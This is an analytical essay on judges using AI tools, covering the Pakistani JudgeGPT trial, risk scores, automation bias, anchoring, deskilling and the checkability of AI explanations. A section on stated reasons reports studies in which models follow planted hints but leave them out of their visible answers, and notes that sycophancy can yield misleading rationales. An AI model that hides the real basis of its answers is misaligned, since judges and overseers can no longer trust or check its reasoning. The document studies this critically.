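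The size of the effect is also hard to believe. By the researchers' conversion, each trained judge closed 38.5 more cases a month, an increase of a third. For 487 judges, that is about 225,000 extra cases in a year. But the paper's usage statistics show that everyone with an account, including the judges who joined in September, sent only about 174,000 prompts between March and December 2024. Each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra closed case on average, even counting those sent to fix grammar or for homework. The average prompt is unlikely to have done that, though a judge might use one good template for many similar cases.

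The data may also contain an error. The paper's summary table lists the average share of trained judges as 1.68 and the maximum as 48, but a share can't be greater than 1. This may only be a slip in the table, but if the same figures went into the main calculation, that calculation would not support the 6.3% figure. A separate calculation based on the number of trained judges also gives a positive effect, but the effect is significant only at the 10% level when all the controls are included.

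JudgeGPT may well have helped courts close more cases, but the trial doesn't establish how many. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* puts a return of $38.50 per dollar in its headline, but that figure depends on the uncertain estimate of 38.5 extra cases per judge. The article also says that most of the gains disappear without training. That is true of how much judges used the tool, but nobody has tested it for closed cases, because the case statistics end before the general-training group started.

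Even a precise count of closed cases would reveal little about the judge's moral agency, because it would not show how judges saved time. In the survey, trained judges reported spending about as many hours on research, writing and administration as the control group did. If they really closed a third more cases in the same hours, they spent about a quarter less time on each. They may have saved that time on typing and looking up procedure, which would be a clear gain for people who have waited years for a decision, or they may have spent less time making up their minds.

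### Appeals and the quality of opinions

Appeals show no sign of a large rise, though one might expect more of them if faster decisions were worse. On average, the losing side appealed in about 19 of every 1,000 closed cases. The rate fell slightly in districts with more trained judges, by less than 1% for the typical increase in exposure, and the fall is only weakly significant.

But appeal rates are a poor measure of the quality of decisions, since someone who can't afford an appeal, or doesn't realise the ruling is wrong, won't bring one. It would be more informative to know how often higher courts reverse rulings by judges who used JudgeGPT. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet measure this, and expect it may take several years for enough appeals to go through.

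To measure the quality of opinions, the researchers used about 4,000 judgments that participants had submitted for their courses. The language model GPT-5-mini compared pairs of opinions by the same judge, one from before the course and one from after it, with the order hidden. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. To check the model's grading, the researchers had two experienced Pakistani lawyers assess 90 of the pairs. Excluding ties, the lawyers agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

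So the model predicted a lawyer's opinion nearly as well as a second lawyer would have, although two graders choosing at random would agree half the time. The improvement is less certain. It rests on 259 judges, passes only the loosest of the usual significance tests and fails a stricter one. The judges chose which opinions to submit, so they may have picked ones they were proud of. The language model may also be biased toward prose that another language model has polished. Readability and the number of legal arguments, two other measures in the trial's original plan, did not change significantly. The researchers also had a model score the opinions for bias against women and in favour of Islam. They found no significant effect, but the margins of error were wide enough to hide one in either direction.

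These measures assess the text of a ruling but not how the judge arrived at it, which matters for the judge's moral agency. A judge who pastes the facts into JudgeGPT, asks for a ruling and signs it may well score higher for clarity and legal reasoning than one who works out the answer alone and explains it clumsily.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

Only the chat logs come close to showing who made the choices. Mehmood and colleagues used a language model with written definitions to label each conversation with the judge's main intention. The table shows the average for the 805 judges in the analysis. The figures add up to slightly less than 100%, partly because some conversations were too short or vague to classify.

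| Main intention | What the judge asks for | Average share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | An explanation of the law or a procedure in general | 54.8% |
| Substantive delegation | The outcome, the reasoning or the written ruling, with little guidance beyond the facts | 18.1% |
| Judge-specified task | Text written or edited to the judge's instructions, after the judge has settled the substance | 17.2% |
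| Seeking feedback | An assessment of the judge's own draft or reasoning | 3.8% |

One judge asked JudgeGPT about a dispute between two brothers over a business. The first brother said it had belonged to their late father and asked the court to order an account of its finances. The second said he had built up the business himself and their father had owned only the land. The judge summarised this in a few lines and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The dispute depends largely on which brother is telling the truth, and JudgeGPT had only the judge's summary to go on. Another judge asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail.

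The average judge asked for the right outcome in a particular case in about 8% of conversations. The median share is above zero, so at least half of the 805 judges made such a request at least once. Substantive delegation also includes requests for reasoning or a full ruling. Users held about 135,000 conversations with JudgeGPT between March 2024 and May 2026. If a fifth of them involved substantive delegation, that would be about 27,000 conversations.

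In March 2025, while the last groups were taking their courses, Pakistan's Supreme Court decided that AI must support judges, not replace them, according to a policy brief by the Islamabad think tank IPRI (2025). A court order reported by the news site Nukta recommends a "trust-but-verify" approach to AI-generated material. Judges can follow that advice when JudgeGPT cites a precedent, because they can open the footnote. The advice is of little use to the judge who asked about the brothers, who can't look up which of them should win and would have to decide the case to verify the answer.

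The labels may overstate or understate how often judges let the tool decide. The classifier processed only what judges typed, not the replies or the final rulings. Some judges who asked who should win may already have decided and wanted to test their view, or may have ignored the answer. A judge could also ask in one conversation whether to grant bail, accept the answer, and then start a new conversation and tell the tool to draft the order. The second conversation would count as a judge-specified task, although the decision had come from the tool. Judges could also have taken their most sensitive questions to ChatGPT, where the researchers couldn't see them. Lawyers checked the grading of opinions, but the paper reports no similar check of these labels.

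Requests in the information category can still favor one side. The paper's example is a request for precedents "for" dismissing an application for an injunction. A judge who has already found good reasons to dismiss the application may only need the citations, but one who is still undecided will get only one side of the law.

### Did training keep the decision with the judge?

Judges who took the targeted course used AI more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions, than those who took general training, much as the lecturer had advised. The Decoder makes the stronger claim that training made judges more likely to decide cases themselves and use AI only to write up their reasons. If so, a few evenings of lectures would bring judges much closer to human-first assistance in the stricter sense.

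The paper says, more cautiously, that one of its charts "suggests" targeted training made judges more confident in making a decision and asking the AI to implement it. But the chart shows the kinds of request judges made, and the researchers didn't measure confidence or observe when anyone reached a decision. A request to correct grammar counts as a judge-specified task, and trained judges asked for more text improvement, so the share of judge-specified tasks would have risen even if these judges had decided their cases exactly as before. The chart's note also names the control group as the comparison group, which must be a mistake, because control judges had no access to JudgeGPT and left no logs.

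Even if targeted training taught judges to use the tool more sensibly and delegate in a smaller share of their prompts, it could still increase how much of the judging they delegated, because they used the tool far more often. Over the same number of weeks, judges with targeted training sent at least four times as many prompts as judges with general training. If each delegated request takes a similar number of prompts, the share would have to fall by about three-quarters just to keep the number of delegated requests per judge the same.

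In a better test, judges would record a provisional outcome before opening the tool and compare it with their final ruling. That would show how often the tool changed their minds and in which kinds of case.

### Risk scores for bail

Researchers have made roughly this comparison for risk scores, an older and much simpler tool. At the bail stage, a score estimates only how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. The score usually comes with a recommendation, so researchers can easily see whether the judge followed it.

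The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in their review. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates its scores from nine factors. Judges chose between releasing a defendant on a signed promise to return, setting a small cash bail and setting a large one. They saw the assessment in some of the 1,891 cases and not in others. When they saw it, they followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more accurate. They were about as likely with the assessment as without it to be too lenient with people who went on to reoffend, or too strict with people who did not. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

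The 70% agreement rate doesn't show how much the assessment influenced judges. Judges who never saw the recommendation would also have agreed with it in many cases, because some defendants are obviously safe to release. Measuring its influence would require subtracting the agreement that would have occurred anyway. The assessment may also have given judges little useful information. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the recommendations on their own made more errors than the judges did, mainly by calling for cash bail when it wasn't needed. A judge who overrode the assessment in the right cases would therefore have done better than one who always followed it.

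### Risk scores at sentencing

Virginia introduced its risk score in 2003 for sentencing, not for pretrial decisions. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk offenders in prison, and the score recommended which of them to divert to another punishment. Stevenson and Doleac studied when judges departed from it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an offender's age, marital status and employment were all linked to more lenient sentences than the score suggested. Being Black was linked to longer sentences than it suggested.

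Some of the leniency may have been a moral choice. A judge might reasonably keep a parent with a steady job out of prison because imprisonment would hurt the whole family. The longer sentences for Black offenders are harder to defend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may explain them. The same freedom to override the score allowed both, so the overrides show that judges kept the final decision without showing that they made it well.

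Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if Virginia's judges had always followed the score, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The estimate is tentative because nobody can observe what imprisoned people would have done if they had been free. The researchers had to assume that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. Even if the estimate is right, whether the decisions would have been better depends on how one weighs less imprisonment against the extra crimes.

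In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, also covered in the review, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended when they overrode it. They used relevant information beyond the score and were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm also looked beyond the score, but they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave before trial.

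### From a score to a draft

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't show judges relying too heavily on risk scores. In Virginia, the score's influence declined over time. They think this should ease fears of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That seems fair for risk scores in American courts, although they point out that good studies cover only a few tools and places.

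Extending the conclusion to language models would be risky. A risk score gives the judge a number but no argument, and it leaves out much of what she has seen in court, so she has an obvious reason to add her own view. JudgeGPT can also supply the argument, in the legal language she would use herself. Disagreeing with it also takes more work, because a judge who rejects a finished ruling has to write another one, perhaps with hundreds of cases waiting, while a judge who rejects a recommendation for cash bail only has to choose a different bond.

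Judges in Dane County received the assessment whether or not they wanted it, whereas judges in Pakistan chose to ask JudgeGPT. A judge who asks for an answer is probably more willing to accept it. Researchers could count overrides in the American studies because each case had a recommendation and a decision to compare. Mehmood and colleagues classified only the judges' prompts, so their figures don't show how often a judge read JudgeGPT's answer and decided the other way.

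## How might AI weaken a judge's own judgement, and does deciding first help?

When a judge asks a chatbot whether to grant bail and then grants it, we can't tell from the chat log whether she would have done so anyway. Using the chatbot could weaken her judgement in several ways. She may accept its answer without enough checking (automation bias), or the answer may influence her view even if she does check it (anchoring). If she asks often, she may slowly lose the ability to decide such cases alone (deskilling). She may also come to feel that her job is to approve decisions rather than make them. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and much of it comes from people who aren't judges.

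### Accepting an answer without checking it

Automation bias can grow out of good experience with a tool. A judge who has checked 99 citations and found them all sound has learned that checking is usually a waste of time, so she may well skip the hundredth. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but judges may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites experiments by Banker and Khetani in which people followed an algorithm's advice even though another available option was plainly better. The participants were not judges. Most of the evidence on judges concerns risk scores, and it is fairly reassuring, since judges often overrode them.

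Laboratory studies of risk scores also show modest effects. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But people had no reason to change predictions that already matched the advice. If they initially agreed with the algorithm in 80 of every 100 cases, seven changes would mean that they gave way in about a third of the disagreements.

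A small average effect can also result from larger effects that cancel out. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Wisconsin bail trial, found that the risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It also found tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it classified as risky. Later analyses found no significant effect on error rates for either sex, so the pattern may have been due to chance.

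Judges' own accounts don't reliably show how much a tool affects them. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of eight judges who used the same kind of risk score, cites earlier research showing that people underestimate the influence of algorithmic advice. One judge said that judges had been asked to defer to the score, although officially they kept full discretion. A judge who obeys such a request will seem to trust the tool too much, when she may only be doing what she thinks the court wants.

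Nobody appears to have measured automation bias in judges who use language models.

### The pull of a number

Careful checking doesn't necessarily protect a judge from anchoring, because a number can influence her even when she knows it is worthless. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, reports three experiments with legal professionals. The participants moved their sentences towards a sentencing demand even when it came from an irrelevant source or they knew it was random. In the last experiment, they set the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give either three or nine months. Those who threw nine chose an average sentence of about 7.8 months, and those who threw three chose about 5.3.

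Later research supports the general finding. Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki (2021) conclude from a meta-analysis of legal decisions that prominent numbers influence damages and prison terms, though several factors may change the strength of the effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also list experiments that found anchoring in professional judges. Most such experiments use invented cases with no real consequences, so judges may take less care than they would in court.

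Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied real court cases in which people had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count the results as evidence of anchoring. A miscalculated recommendation resembles an AI's mistaken suggestion because it gives the judge a wrong number with apparent authority. But judges are supposed to take guidelines seriously, so some of the influence may reflect duty rather than anchoring.

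A tool can also influence a sentence without suggesting one. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023), law students who saw past cases with harsher sentences gave harsher sentences themselves. Cases with lighter sentences had no significant effect. The students had little training in sentencing, so experienced judges might respond differently.

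None of these experiments gave a judge a complete draft. A draft's reasons might make it a stronger anchor than a number. They might also make it a weaker one, because a judge who finds a weak step in the argument can reject the conclusion, whereas a bare "36 months" gives no reasoning to check. No study of judges appears to settle this.

### Measuring the influence of advice

Psychologists often measure how far advice moves someone by a quantity called the weight of advice:

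weight of advice = (final view − initial view) ÷ (advice − initial view)

Suppose a judge thinks a burglar should serve 24 months. She then asks an AI tool, which suggests 36, and she settles on 28. She has moved 4 of the 12 months between her first figure and the tool's, so the weight she gave the advice is 4 ÷ 12, or one third. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. The measure doesn't work if the tool suggests the same sentence she first chose, because the calculation would then divide by zero.

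If the judge sees the AI's suggestion first, she never forms an unaided view to put into the formula. Observers can see only that the tool suggested 36 months and she imposed 28, which could happen whether the tool influenced her a lot or very little.

| Sentence she would have chosen alone | Weight of advice if she imposes 28 months |
|---|---|
| 12 months | two thirds |
| 20 months | one half |
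| 24 months | one third |
| 28 months | zero |
| 30 months | minus one third |

In the last row, the judge moved away from the advice, perhaps because she found the suggestion excessive. She can't reliably fill in the left-hand column afterwards, because her memory of what she would have done may have shifted towards 36.

Researchers can still measure the average influence on a group of judges. They could show a randomly chosen half a suggestion of 36 months and the other half a suggestion of 12. If the first half gave sentences averaging 30 months and the second 22, a 24-month difference in the advice would have produced an 8-month difference in the sentences, an average influence of one third. The same calculation for the loaded-dice experiment gives about four-tenths. But the average doesn't show how much a particular judge was influenced, so a defendant can't use it to work out how much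 the tool added to his sentence.

A high weight can be justified, for example if the tool pointed out a previous conviction that the judge had overlooked. The formula also needs numerical answers. For a yes-or-no question like whether to evict a tenant, a court can only record whether the judge switched sides, which misses a change from fairly doubtful to completely sure.

### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days and not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived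 and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, even long experience did little to prevent it.

But the two periods that Budzyń and colleagues compared differed in other ways. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have missed more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another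 possible explanation. Its search found only this one study with direct evidence on deskilling.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), produced a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

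| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial could have missed a small loss of skill, especially among the inexperienced doctors, some of whom performed very few examinations in the last phase.

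Timing may explain why the studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. They cite a study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was marking spots for them. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost a habit of searching rather than an ability. A judge who is used to AI highlighting filings might likewise read an unmarked file less thoroughly, and recover the habit after a few months without the tool.

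No study appears to have examined deskilling in judges, and a good one would be hard to design. No test can confirm that a forty-minute gap between floor inspections was unreasonable, the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma. Researchers could give judges a problem with a generally accepted answer, such as whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies, before and after a year of using AI. This would test whether the judges could still find and apply the right rule, but not whether they had become worse at weighing one person's hardship against another's loss.

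The worry about moral skills therefore relies mainly on a philosophical argument. Iannuccilli, in *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI*, draws on Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, who holds that people acquire virtues by practising them and can lose moral skills by handing moral choices to machines. This is plausible for a judge who stops making those choices altogether, but less clear for one who uses AI to find case law and still decides every case herself. New judges and law clerks may be at greater risk than experienced judges, because they learn partly by writing the memos and drafts that AI can now write. The colonoscopy studies don't address that risk, since even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had already performed 100 examinations.

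### From author to approver

A judge can check an AI's draft carefully and keep all her skills, yet no longer be the one who decides the sentence. Suppose the law allows 18 to 40 months for a burglary. If she starts with the file, she asks what this burglar deserves and arrives at 24 months. If she starts with a draft that imposes 36, she may ask only whether 36 is acceptable, and sign because it is. The burglar then serves an extra year, even though she has overlooked no error and an appeal court that asks whether the sentence was within the permitted range will find nothing wrong.

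Iannuccilli uses the term "deresponsibilization" for the risk that users will see themselves as "mere executors of the system's decisions". The judge remains legally responsible, but she may feel less responsible because someone or something else proposed the answer.

The closest evidence from judges concerns bail. According to *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, Albright (2023) isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how much risk judges were willing to take. Albright's explanation is that judges can use a recommendation to defend themselves against blame. If a released man commits a violent crime, people will blame a judge who released him on her own initiative, but a judge who followed the official tool's recommendation can point to it.

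A recommendation that shields a timid judge from blame can help her do the right thing, such as releasing someone she would otherwise have jailed to protect herself. But it also shields her when the recommendation is wrong. Albright's finding concerns blame from other people, which is related to but distinct from a judge's own sense of responsibility. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether judges who approve AI drafts feel less responsible for the result.

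### Experiments on deciding first

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is the most direct remedy for anchoring. Much of the recent work on it builds on *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates while keeping a similar taste. Some participants saw an AI suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to either decide first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it. Taken together, these three obstacles led people to follow wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. The benefit was greater for participants who enjoy effortful thinking.

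A later experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), is closer to judging. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had participants judge defendants accused of various crimes, with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own view. The participants were not judges, and the cases were simulated.

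Professionals show a similar pattern. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first seems to have made them more independent but also more stubborn. A judge who has written down a sentence of 24 months may likewise stick to it despite a good reason to change it.

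Deciding first did not make the radiologists slower, but they had to look at the X-ray either way. A judge who uses AI to avoid reading 600 pages would lose most of the time she hoped to save if she had to decide first. Deciding first adds much less work when she wants help with drafting. She has already read the file and heard the parties, so she needs only a few minutes to write down the outcome and her main reasons. Samantha Jessner follows this order in Los Angeles, deciding before she asks for a draft.

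Courts could make judges decide first by having their software lock the AI draft until the judge enters a provisional view. This would also record the initial view needed to calculate the weight of advice. A judge in a hurry could get past the lock by typing any number, so requiring a sentence or two of reasons would help. Judges might also fear that a losing party would demand to see the provisional view and use it on appeal, and so be tempted to record something safe rather than what they really thought.

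Deciding first helps with some of these four problems more than others. It limits anchoring on the outcome, but not on a chronology or summary that the judge read earlier. It gives her practice in deciding, which should slow deskilling, and it means that at least the first answer is her own. But it does little to make her check the citations in a draft that agrees with her, and she may even check them less carefully because the draft confirms her view.

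### Showing two answers instead of one

Another approach, which Iannuccilli discusses under the name "Judicial AI", is a system that presents arguments for conflicting decisions and leaves the user to choose, much as a judge hears both sides. Despite its name, the design isn't specific to courts. Her example is a hospital allocating scarce intensive-care beds. The user first writes down initial thoughts, then sees three options based on fairness, efficiency and human value. The user must give moral reasons for the choice and wait through a compulsory pause before submitting it. A final screen asks whether the user has really decided or just followed the AI.

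Iannuccilli simulated the example with the model Claude and doesn't report testing it on users, so it shows what such a system might look like, but not whether it works.

In the hospital patient's eviction case, such a tool could draft the best opinion for the landlord and the best one for the tenant. The judge couldn't sign both, so she would have to choose. The two drafts would be especially useful if the tenant had no lawyer. Where both parties have capable lawyers, their briefs already argue each side well, so the tool would mainly give the judge more to read.

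Presenting two sides doesn't guarantee balance, because the tool still selects the options and may argue one better than the other. In the sentencing experiment with law students, only the harsh cases shifted decisions. If judges respond in the same way, a tool that shows one harsh case and one lenient one will still push sentences upwards. Two opinions would also be misleading when the law has a clear answer. If a tenant has plainly missed a deadline to appeal, for example, an argument that she met it could make the question seem open.

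### Is the human in the loop worth defending?

Judges working without AI do not always weigh each case themselves, although all these remedies assume that they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment on bail decisions, a simple rule using only two factors best described the decisions of three-quarters of the participants. An overloaded judge may already be approving other people's answers without much reading.

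This is a serious objection to any comparison between AI-assisted judges and ideal ones. If a judge would otherwise copy the prosecutor's figure, a tool that made her look at the defendant's job and family ties could involve her more in the decision. But an AI recommendation may look neutral, while a prosecutor's openly comes from one side. The defence can also answer the prosecutor's recommendation in court, but it may not know that the judge has seen one from an AI. Heavy workloads also increase the risk of automation bias, so the courts with the best reason to want AI may be the least able to supervise it.

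Supporters of AI reply that it would reduce the workload. If a tool saved twenty minutes on each of thirty routine motions, the judge would have ten more hours for hard cases. That could strengthen her judgement more than locking in her own draft first, provided she got those hours, but a court with a backlog may give her more motions instead. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan doesn't show that judges moved time to harder cases. A judge also gets much of her practice from routine cases.

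Some critics go further and doubt that keeping a human in the loop is as safe as people assume. It may appeal to people largely because it is the middle option between banning AI and letting it decide. It also provides someone to blame, but neither of these reasons shows that the human catches mistakes. A court that assumes judges will correct a tool might even buy one it would never trust to work alone, and end up with worse decisions than if it had demanded a better tool.

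The critics propose instead that software take over whole tasks that don't need a judge, such as transcribing hearings, and that the judge do all the evaluation herself. That would be sensible where the tasks can be separated, but it doesn't settle what to do about summaries, which save a great deal of time and also influence the result.

The bail research gives the critics only partial support. The score didn't make judges in the Wisconsin trial more accurate, but some judges in another study improved on the algorithm by overriding it. The argument that someone must be answerable for the decision doesn't depend on accuracy, though it can't justify a judge who merely signs what the machine recommends.

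Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, proposes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that public bodies should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. A court could produce some of that evidence before using AI drafts on live cases. It could put a few serious mistakes into AI drafts for closed cases, then give the files and drafts to judges who hadn't seen the cases before. Half would record their own decision before opening the draft, and the court would compare how many mistakes each half caught.

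## What kind of explanation lets a judge check an AI's output?

A judge can catch a mistake in an AI's output only if she has something to check it against. Most tools give reasons with their answers, but those reasons may not be enough. People use the word "explanation" for three different things, and only one of them helps much with checking.

### An account, an argument or a piece of evidence

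Suppose a company sues over an unpaid credit card, and an AI tool advises the judge that the company sued in time. If the judge asks why, the tool might describe how it produced the answer. It might report that it found a payment date on page 2 of the complaint, compared it with the filing date and never retrieved the bank statements. This account is faithful if it reports what actually happened in the system. The tool might instead argue that the law allows four years to sue and that the last payment was made less than four years before the filing. That argument could be sound even if the tool reached its answer some other way. Or the tool might show the judge evidence, such as the sentence that states the payment date, with a link to the page so that she can check it herself.

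A judge can easily mistake an argument that supports an AI's output for an account of how the AI produced it. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in law an unfaithful explanation can look principled while hiding biased or arbitrary patterns.

A faithful account can also make a poor legal argument. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, used LEGAL-BERT, a small model that classifies legal texts, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two techniques to pick out the passages behind each prediction. To test whether these passages really mattered, they compared the model's confidence with and without them:

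sufficiency = 1 − (confidence from the whole text − confidence from the passages alone)

comprehensiveness = confidence from the whole text − confidence without the passages

Suppose the model is 90% confident of a violation after processing the whole text, 85% from the passages alone and 30% without them. Sufficiency is then 0.95 and comprehensiveness 0.60, so the prediction probably did depend on the passages. The researchers also adjusted both scores against a blank text. In the study, the passages scored well for faithfulness but differed substantially from the ones legal experts would rely on. The experts assessed only ten cases, so this is an early result. A judge who learned that a model relied on irrelevant passages would have good reason to distrust it, but she still wouldn't know whether there had been a violation.

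### Why a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones

When a judge asks a chatbot to explain its answer, the chatbot just generates more text rather than running a test like that. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, says these self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that a model's tendency to please its user can produce a coherent but misleading rationale.

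Many newer models write a long working text before the answer, which might be a better guide to how they reached it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the working text with the visible answer in 12 publicly downloadable models. He gave the models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured a wrong answer, or information from a supposedly leaked source. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the working text contained words connected with the hint but the visible answer did not. Both texts contained such words in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%.

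The share of cases in which only the working text mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Answers mostly also mentioned the hint when it came from the professor, but usually omitted it when it was leaked information. The equivalent in court would be a model that bases a bail recommendation on an inadmissible rumour in the file, then drafts an order that cites only the charge and the defendant's record.

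These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, and his search would miss a paraphrase. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, two automatic ways of scoring faithfulness gave 69.7% and 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Young's results are therefore better evidence that visible reasons are incomplete than that they are false, but a judge who reads only the answer can't tell what it leaves out.

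A judge often can't read the reasoning an AI model generates before its answer. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model usually generated more reasoning than answer, but OpenAI does not release the reasoning. It provides at most a short summary, which was empty in half the cases with the simplest prompt.

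### Good reasons for wrong answers

Good legal arguments do not reliably come with correct answers. Raina and colleagues had three law students rate GPT-5.4's reasoning against the court's. Step-by-step instructions from a legal expert raised the average rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But with the instructions the model predicted 77% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 82% without them, a difference of one case in 22. A program that always answered "violation" would also have scored 77%. Twenty-two cases are too few to show that the instructions made the predictions worse, but the higher-rated assessments did not match the court's result more often.

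Readers may still find them more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no factual questions each and showed them answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
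|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers again. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which partly explains the high agreement with errors. Judges may also be harder to persuade on matters of law.

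The sources also helped less than they might have, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but ignored them. A link helps mainly if someone follows it, and a hurried judge may be satisfied just to see it there. Participants agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself, so a model that contradicts itself less often might remove one of the few warning signs that readers notice.

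Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a theory that fits these results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person check the answer. For example, if an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to be sure, but if the AI draws the route, she can check it in seconds. They list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. Explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone in only five, and those were the five in which the explanation allowed checking. Fok and Weld knew the results when they classified the studies, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. But they have a good reason for ranking checking above faithfulness in an individual case, because a route out of the maze is correct however the AI found it.

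### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The best test of this idea in court concerns debt collection. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. In debt cases, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to review. Many come from debt buyers, which purchase unpaid debts and collect them. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so there is usually nobody to point out that a debt is too old or the amount is wrong.

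Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first checked how well the existing review works. With the court's judges and research attorneys, they wrote guidelines for seven legal requirements. Trained law students then applied these to 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Three students assessed each requirement, and the majority decided. The students found that 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as an expired time limit. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. If the 4% holds for 30,000 requests a year, about 1,200 people a year lose cases that the court should have rejected.

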